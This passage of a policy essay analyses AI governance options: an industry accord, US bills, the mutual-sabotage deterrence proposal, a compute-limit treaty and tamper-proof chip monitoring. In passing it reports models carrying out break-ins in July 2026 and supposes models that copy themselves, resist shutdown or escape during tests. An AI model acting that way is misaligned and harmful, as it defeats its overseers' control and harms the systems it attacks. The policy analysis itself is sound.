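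In finance, however, the law supports each layer. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board to inspect auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. The Accord has no such board or penalties. AI auditors also lack agreed standards for deciding whether a model is safe, whereas accountants have had decades to develop theirs.

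None of the four layers directly limits how fast a company develops AI, though development might slow if an auditor found a serious problem and the board decided to wait. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They can discuss safety at these meetings, but the arrangement doesn't give them permission to agree on a pace of development. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse an illegal agreement by showing that officials had known of it and quietly approved.

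Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, with Clayton in charge. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps leading the world in AI, according to iDNES.cz (2026). It also has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in regulation, as the conservative outlet RedState reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk:

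- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

If the 120 days started with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadlines, so the Force will have little time to see whether the new controls work before it must make recommendations. It might advise Congress to turn the Accord into law, which the document leaves open. But Vice President Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

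### What a binding rule would change

Another suggestion in the LessWrong discussion was to add a government regulator to the race model. Suppose the regulator forbids any team from going below a safety level of 0.5. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose 0.7, because the follower would have to break the rule to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls to 30%, whether it would otherwise have been 60% or 80%. Enmity no longer matters much, because even a team that hates losing can't legally go below 0.5.

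A rule that covers only the leader can do harm. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the leader has to keep its safety level at 0.5, and the follower can win with a level just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth nearly 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for holding back, so the follower races and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%. A federal law would cover all the leading American developers, so competition among them would resemble the first case. Developers in China could ignore the law unless they wanted American customers. They are several months behind, which gives American companies some room to be careful, but how much depends on how strict the rule is.

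The laws closest to taking effect mostly require companies to report. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. Reports help officials learn from accidents and make it harder for companies to hide them, but they do less to stop companies from taking risks that have not yet caused an accident.

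The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal rules for advanced AI. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. The race model suggests that such disclosures should go to the government in confidence, because publishing them would show rivals how close the race was.

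The bill would also override state AI laws only where they are less strict than the federal one. Companies often prefer a single national standard because it gives them one set of rules to follow. Supporters of state laws reply that a weak federal standard would remove protections people already have. Under Trahan's version, New York could keep any rule stricter than the federal one. Lawmakers have not settled the question, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

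Other proposals would make independent evaluation continuous or require certain companies to keep a working "kill switch" for their systems. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. This proposal is the closest to the regulator in the race model, because officials could stop a careless developer before it won. Some lawmakers would go further, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

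The November elections improved the prospects for such laws. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. An Associated Press poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

Even so, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Until a bill becomes law, the companies can end their pauses at any time, and the president can decide how seriously to take the Accord.

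## A proposal to keep rivals level by threat of sabotage

A law that slows every American developer leaves Chinese developers free to carry on, and no regulator has authority over both countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage can partly make up for the lack of a regulator. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They claim that any great power will disable a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and that since every power knows this, none will dare to try for dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

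If they are right, distributed control has what a stable arrangement needs, a force that pushes back harder as one side gets further ahead.

### What is already true and what states would have to build

A rival's superintelligence could endanger a state in two ways. If the rival keeps control of the system, the rival may use it to develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps including a way to disable nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, the system may threaten every country. A state that fears either outcome gains little by waiting for the project to finish. It could respond with anything from covert interference to open attack.

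The paper's abstract describes AI superpowers as already in this position, but one of the paper's answers to common questions says only that they may soon be. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points to several weaknesses of today's projects. Frontier training needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most developers guard their secrets poorly, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. A developer could fix these problems, but the time and effort would slow it down relative to its competitors.

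Vulnerability alone only tempts rivals to attack. To turn it into steadier deterrence, governments would have to tell one another which projects they won't tolerate and establish a set of responses that escalate from mild ones. They would put large data centres far from cities and limit their protection to avoid alarming rivals, which would leave some of each state's most valuable property open to attack. Eventually, they would also let each other verify what the data centres were doing.

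Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, separates this argument's prediction from its recommendation in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Someone could believe that states will sabotage each other's projects and still think it a terrible way to run the world, or like the idea but doubt that any government would carry it out.

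### When a threat of sabotage would calm anyone

For the threat to make AI development more stable, five things have to be true:

- Each state can see what its rivals are building.
- The states agree, at least roughly, on what is forbidden.
- A state that sees a forbidden project can disable it in time.
- It can do so without starting a wider war.
- A state that holds back expects to be better off for it.

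A simple rule shows how much depends on the first two. As a simplification, suppose a state acts against a rival's project if

$p \times L > C$

where *p* is the probability that the project gives the rival dominance, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of acting, including the risk of war. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 20, the state acts whenever it puts the probability above 20%.

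Now suppose American officials think their country's biggest project has a 10% chance of leading to dominance. They know China's rule and conclude that they are safe. Chinese analysts, working from stolen documents and satellite pictures, put the chance at 30%. They calculate an expected loss of 30, which is more than they expect to lose by attacking, so China attacks. The Americans believe the project is well below the limit, so they see the attack as unprovoked and retaliate. The two governments end up in a war neither wanted because they applied the same rule to different estimates.

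Two honest estimates could plausibly differ by that much. Testers who could run DeepSeek V4 Pro as often as they liked still disagreed by months about how far behind it was. Spies judging an unfinished foreign model would have much less evidence.

Even analysts with no bias would make dangerous mistakes. Suppose the true probability is 15%, so that China shouldn't attack, and its analysts' estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. There is then a 31% chance that their estimate exceeds 20% and they recommend an attack. If they start afresh each year and their errors are independent, they have an 84% chance of recommending an attack within five years. (Real errors would probably persist from year to year, which would lower the figure.) The same analysts would miss a project with a true probability of 25% in 31% of their assessments.

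Fear of being attacked makes this worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes a spiral in which each side concludes that the other is about to attack and that it should attack first. The rule also produces this spiral. If China believes that a conflict with a loss of 20 has an even chance of happening anyway, starting one adds only 10 to its expected loss, and its limit falls from 20% to 10%. The United States sees that the limit has fallen and has more reason to expect an attack.

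### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The proposal's name suggests a comparison with nuclear weapons, which Wildeford and Delaney make feature by feature in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The table draws on their list.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response | A nuclear attack | Progress beyond a point nobody has defined |
| Warning | States can see missiles coming | Outsiders must judge what a model can do |
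| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the rival gains its advantage |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| Accidents | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | A system may escape its developer's control |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak so far |

The most important difference from nuclear deterrence is timing. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first still gets hit back, so neither side gains by hurrying. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the proposal reverses this logic by making the first strike the normal way of keeping order. He and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier essay, which he quotes.

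Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it defeats the proposal. They say the nuclear parallel was a teaching aid. In their view, sabotage doesn't need a surviving arsenal, because it comes before any attack. They argue that it can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because the risk of losing the project is enough. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though real conditions often didn't fit its textbook assumptions well.

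They prefer the precedent of the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. It is a closer parallel, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. American officials considered attacking China's bomb programme in the early 1960s, when China had no bomb either, and decided not to. States have attacked dangerous projects in weaker countries, but the history of nuclear rivalry gives more reason to doubt than to expect that a state would openly attack a project in a country that could destroy its cities.

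### What a rival could see, and where it would draw the line

AI Frontiers' critique gives several reasons why governments may misjudge one another. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers, although they were already watching Chinese AI closely. The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, many of them spread over several sites. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can often also steal what the rival has learned.

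The events of 2026 support these doubts. OpenAI resumed training in October but took three weeks to announce it, which would have misled any foreign government relying on public statements. OpenAI and Anthropic also learned of their own models' break-ins only afterwards, and a foreign intelligence service can hardly count on finding out before the developer does.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They are right that rejecting the proposal would not remove the danger. But unlike a policy of leaving rivals alone, the proposal depends on good visibility.

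The line that would trigger sabotage is just as hard to identify. The paper's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated form of recursive self-improvement, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. A small lead could then compound into a decisive one, as in Sytsma's simulated races with an intelligence explosion.

Critics raise two problems with this line. The first is that AI research is being automated gradually, so a developer could hand over one more task each month without ever doing anything that looked like a sudden violation, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. The second is timing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, says that waiting until automated researchers are at work leaves action to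 the last possible moment. Some people it cites think the step from there to superintelligence could be too fast for anyone to detect and respond to.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that that step would take months or years in most forecasts, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also work without an exact threshold.

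Vagueness probably makes a cautious government more cautious, but it does less to prevent the accident in the example above, where American officials thought they were well within the limit. The power grid is also an easier case because everyone can tell when the power fails, while two governments could disagree for months over whether a laboratory had automated its research.

Inspections would help, and the paper suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI thinks this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing. The state could threaten something else the rival values until the rival allowed inspections, but that would be blackmail between nuclear powers, which MIRI says seems to have no precedent.

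MIRI would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering enough compute for frontier training. Outsiders can see a chip factory. But such a line would forbid all advanced AI development, including the useful part, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to stop only bids for dominance.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A large frontier project has many copies of its work and more than one site. MIRI expects attacks to cause delay rather than failure, because a developer can restore an earlier saved version of its model and rebuild what it has lost. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also describes two tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither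 stopped, though MIRI admits the sample is limited. Mazarr goes further and thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

Under the simple rule, such doubts quickly weaken the threat. If sabotage has only a 50% chance of working, China must think dominance 40% likely before it acts. If the United States also promises retaliation severe enough to raise the expected harm to China from acting from 20 to 60, that threshold rises to 120%, so China never acts. Wildeford and Delaney describe a very similar strategy for the United States, with hardened data centres, secrecy and a commitment to massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

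Such a strategy might protect the American project, but only by making China desperate sooner. By the paper's logic, a state that hardens its project and refuses to talk reveals its intentions, so rivals may attack before the work is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models.

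RAND's critics also doubt that fear of sabotage would make a state give up. A government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose dominance is worth 100, an attempt costs 5, and sabotage stops nine attempts in ten. The expected value of an attempt is then 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, compared with 0 for stopping. The government would hold back only if restraint brought it something worth more than 5, such as a rival's promise to slow down too.

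Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, who would have to divert money from research to defence and would face growing pressure at each step. They don't believe that a state expecting this would keep racing regardless. Delaney sees some reason for optimism about the reward. If China were frightened enough to attack American data centres, he argues, it would probably also accept limits on its own data centres in exchange for an American slowdown, and the American public cares much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China.

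### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives a rough probability for each. He assumes the United States leads, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks or sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60%).
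3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that the mechanism slows AI development by at least six months. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, or about two such cases for every three in which the threat works. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, and he notes that the threat might also work without an attack if the United States saw it coming and chose not to race. Still, anyone who recommends the arrangement has to accept something like those odds or explain why the ladder of responses would improve them.

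The threat is useful only when a decisive lead takes months or a few years to build, because speed affects the first two steps in opposite ways. If AI improves too fast, China has no time to notice. If it improves slowly, China can keep up by copying or stealing, as it largely has so far, and the United States never gets close to dominance.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. The more pressing dangers would then be separate emergencies, caused for example by criminals with better tools or by AI systems acting on their own. He thought the first might be months away. The break-ins of July 2026 fit his description, and attacking a Chinese data centre would not have prevented them.

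His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI. Each side would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and harden its infrastructure to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April 2026. They consider it dangerous to believe that whoever reaches AGI first will win an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive a conflict.

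Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres left exposed so that no one can race for dominance without risking sabotage, while the RAND writers want them protected so that no one is tempted to strike. A government could do serious harm by following either approach while its rival followed the other. If the United States dispersed and fortified its data centres to ease tensions, a Chinese government that had adopted the sabotage doctrine would see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

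Mazarr's plan would be the safer one if AI keeps advancing in small steps and followers stay within months of the front-runners. It would help much less if recursive self-improvement produced a sudden lead, because governments are least likely to keep a promise not to attack when they think they are about to lose everything. Mazarr recognises that political leaders who believed a rival was about to gain such a lead might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

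### A delay, with states in charge

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that the standoff isn't meant to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years" until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. The proposal is best understood as a way to delay the end of distributed control.

The threat of sabotage would probably do less to keep rivals level over time. It depends on frontier AI needing a few enormous data centres, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Sabotage that sets a leader back by six months also leaves in place whatever feedback was making its lead compound, so the rival might have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time. Nuclear deterrence doesn't weaken in this way, because a submarine that can strike back today can do so next year without having fired anything.

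Even while it lasted, the arrangement would preserve only part of today's distribution of control. Very few governments could make the threat. Each would have to restrain its own companies, since a private laboratory that automated its research without permission could provoke an attack on the country. American officials who took the threat seriously would want to know about every large training run and be able to stop it. The standoff would keep the United States and China independent of each other, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have much less freedom to decide what to build.

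A few years' delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on limits they could check. One possible tool is a chip that can prove how its owner has used it. However, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that rival states would first have to trust the chip's design. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't hurry to build such systems without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could provide one. That fear could also lead governments to hide their most important projects, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

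## A proposed international limit on training, and how the option could be lost

Even if fear of sabotage gave the United States and China a few more years, they would still need an agreement to replace it. Researchers at MIRI have drafted one, article by article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop AI from becoming more capable anywhere in the world, possibly for decades, while people keep using the models they already have.

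The main tool is a training-compute threshold, a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations a training run may use. The threshold applies to compute because inspectors can estimate it in advance. Limiting what models can do would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

### What the agreement would require

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
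| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | The developer shows its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Leading developers passed the upper limit some time ago. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup>. The proposal would let the owners of these models keep running them.

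Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into data centres declared to the other members. Private companies could still own the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models freely but could train a forbidden one only very slowly.

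Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. There they would check, in person and with cameras and power measurements, that its owner was running existing models and not training new ones. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so one simple safeguard would be to connect the chips with slow cables.

The agreement would also forbid or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps developers train models outside monitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if some disappeared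 to join a secret project.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council, and each would have a veto. Other countries could join and keep their chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack a project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

The draft requires the council to approve each surprise inspection unanimously, so either of the two countries could block an inspection of its own suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Blocking an inspection would itself look suspicious, and both countries would still have spies and satellites. But a government might then have to act on suspicion alone, which is what makes sabotage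 so dangerous.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want such an agreement. In *The Closing Window* (2026), their MIRI colleague Peter Barnett asks whether one would still be possible if governments changed their minds later. He lists 15 developments that could make a limit much harder or impossible to impose, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

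| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners learn to deceive chip monitors | Governments can't find existing chips; they can't track new ones | |
| Thresholds | | Developers train across scattered clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new kind of AI needs much less compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
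| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between countries change | |

The developments that governments could reverse are mostly political. Leaders who refuse inspections this year might accept them after a serious accident. But if an efficient training method had become public in the meantime, they couldn't make it secret again. Waiting for political support could therefore make a limit harder to enforce, even if that support eventually arrives.

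Chips are fairly easy to find now because most are in large data centres. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it might become quite difficult to find fewer than 100. Smugglers leave few records, and governments may refuse to let foreigners into military data centres. A state that expected a ban might also stockpile chips.

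The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. At the speed assumed in the draft, 1,000 H100s, or about 0.005% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 12 days. But 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the same chips more than three years, so a small hidden cluster would be most dangerous if its owners also had better algorithms.

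Barnett recommends keeping chip production concentrated, partly by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. This could backfire, because American chip controls have also encouraged China to build its own supply chain. If China joined the agreement, inspectors could watch Chinese factories too, but they would have more sites to watch and more designs to understand.

### How a threshold erodes

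As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the compute needed falls *r*-fold a year, a total fall of *F*-fold takes

$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln r}$

years. The table starts with an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today, exactly the proposed limit.

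| Compute needed for the same ability | If it falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> operations | After 2.1 years | After 6.7 months |
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations | After 4.2 years | After 13.5 months |

By the last row, a developer could train the model in a week on 16 H100s without asking anyone.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would also have to shrink the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, a limit that began at 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in eight months if it fell 60-fold a year. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

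The proposal could look either durable or nearly useless, depending on which of the two rates is right. The 60-fold estimate is for matching an ability that another developer has already reached, which is probably easier than reaching a new one. The estimate is still relevant because a government trying to contain a known danger needs to know how soon others could reproduce it.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. If the restrictions made two years of progress take four, every time in the table would double. The restrictions would be less reliable against a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the compute needed about 7-fold, which is roughly two years' progress at the slower rate. Inspectors might have no warning of a similar discovery made in secret.

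Developers could also spread a large training run over many small clusters connected by the internet. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, using participants who didn't have to trust one another. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a skilled group might disguise its traffic.

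### Why it is easier to restrain training than use

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Those would make at most 2,000 clusters of 10,000, but 2.5 million clusters of eight. Inspectors might be able to watch the large clusters, but they would have little hope of watching all the small ones.

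A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers spread the work over thousands of chips and save the model repeatedly. Even after the deletion, other countries might therefore demand to monitor the developer for years.

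Even that would not help if the developer had published the weights. If the model could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down, governments might have to consider measures as drastic as electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Barnett mentions a RAND study of both and doubts that either would necessarily work.

He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do great harm directly, help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Eight of his other 14 pathways, from untracked chips to a war between the United States and China, can lead directly to someone training such a model.

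Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement may need revising. Models have also become capable enough to carry out the break-ins of July 2026. A ban on further training would leave those hacking abilities in place, though it could still prevent much worse ones. The longer governments wait, the more they would have to restrict the use of models as well as their training.

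### Objections to the limit

Scher and colleagues assume most of the danger that would justify their proposed agreement. They acknowledge that they don't fully defend the claim that developers are on course to lose control of superintelligence, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

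Whether someone should want to stop depends on how large they believe the risk is. If 4.9% is the most risk worth taking, as in one version of Jones's model, they should want to stop if they believe the risk is 10% but not if they believe it is 1%. The draft would also delay any medicines and other benefits that better general-purpose AI might bring.

Barnett's argument depends less on this assumption, because he asks only that governments keep the option open. Tracking chips and studying how to monitor them would cost far less than a halt, and even a government that doubts the danger might consider this a reasonable precaution. He also advises governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This is a sensible reason to take inexpensive precautions but a weaker reason for an immediate ban, since the same uncertainty would have justified a ban in any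 earlier year.

Monitoring would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may train a model, which would end distributed control for developers everywhere. They would also keep records on researchers and might be able to switch off chips remotely. France and India would have no vote unless the two governments let them onto the council. Relaxing the rules would need both governments' consent, so either could keep the limit in force as long as the other stayed in the agreement.

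Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, governments would have built the surveillance unnecessarily and might be reluctant to give it up.

The third difficulty is that a rival may cheat. Scher and colleagues rely on several kinds of evidence, since a secret project would need chips, electricity and experienced staff, and any of the staff might report it. They propose offering informants asylum. These measures make a large secret project risky for the government that tries it, but they work less well against a few researchers looking for a better algorithm.

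A country could also leave the agreement. Its chips would still be in its data centres, so it could begin a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the useful work that existing models do. Scher and colleagues decided to keep the chips, which makes their plan easier to accept but also means a country could abandon it more easily.

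### Chips that could prove how their owners use them

Special hardware might let states check one another's training runs without seeing everything about them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could record how much computing the chip does for a training run and sign the record with a secret key. The processors in a data centre could then combine their records and confirm that a developer had used fewer than, say, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model.

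If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its key, so it could no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. The owners could set the processor to only report on the chip, or an authority could make it block forbidden work. To keep the rules up to date, the processor could stop the chip unless it received new software every three months or so.

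Such hardware would reduce the need for foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings, but whoever controlled the software updates would have great power over the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share this power, and that the whole design should be open to inspection. They are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones might be less secure. It is much harder to secure a chip against a government with a laboratory and plenty of time than against a thief.

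The hardware is also not ready. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that secure mechanisms will take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Companies would then have to build the mechanisms into new chips or add them to existing ones. The security features that cloud customers already buy to protect their data could provide some of the parts. An agreement in the next few years would still have to rely mostly on people with access to the buildings.

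### What governments have done so far

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. But on 23 September 2026, the chief executives of two leading companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. At the General Assembly the day before, President Trump had rejected international regulation of AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

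Two days after the executives spoke, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that China called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The announcement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits anyone's training. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's agents escaped during a test and attacked Chinese computers. Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their agreement gradually, starting with measures to build confidence and share information. A more useful next step would be for each side to tell the other where its largest data centres are, as Barnett suggests. That would give inspectors a list to check later and reveal little new, since satellite images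 already show most of these sites.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their bill, says it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology to be destroyed, according to Scripps News. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

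The bill defines superintelligence very widely, including AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI. Axios reports that on the day Astra was released, OpenAI's president said it might qualify as AGI, so a strict regulator could decide that the ban covered a product already on sale. Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT."

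A compute limit would make the pause easier to apply. If Congress set it at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's systemic-risk rule, developers could do training runs ten times as large as the MIRI draft allows. Even at the slower rate of progress, after 2.1 years a developer within the limit could match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today. If the new agency took several years to start work, Congress or the agency would need to lower the limit in the meantime.

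Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. To address this, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the president would conduct the negotiations, and the current president doesn't want a limit.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Sanders and Casar had asked Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses in November, which they did. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a veto.

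The FRONTIER Act is a less ambitious bill that might matter more for an eventual treaty, because a president can't credibly promise China that American companies will stop training unless American law lets officials stop them. As introduced in July, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
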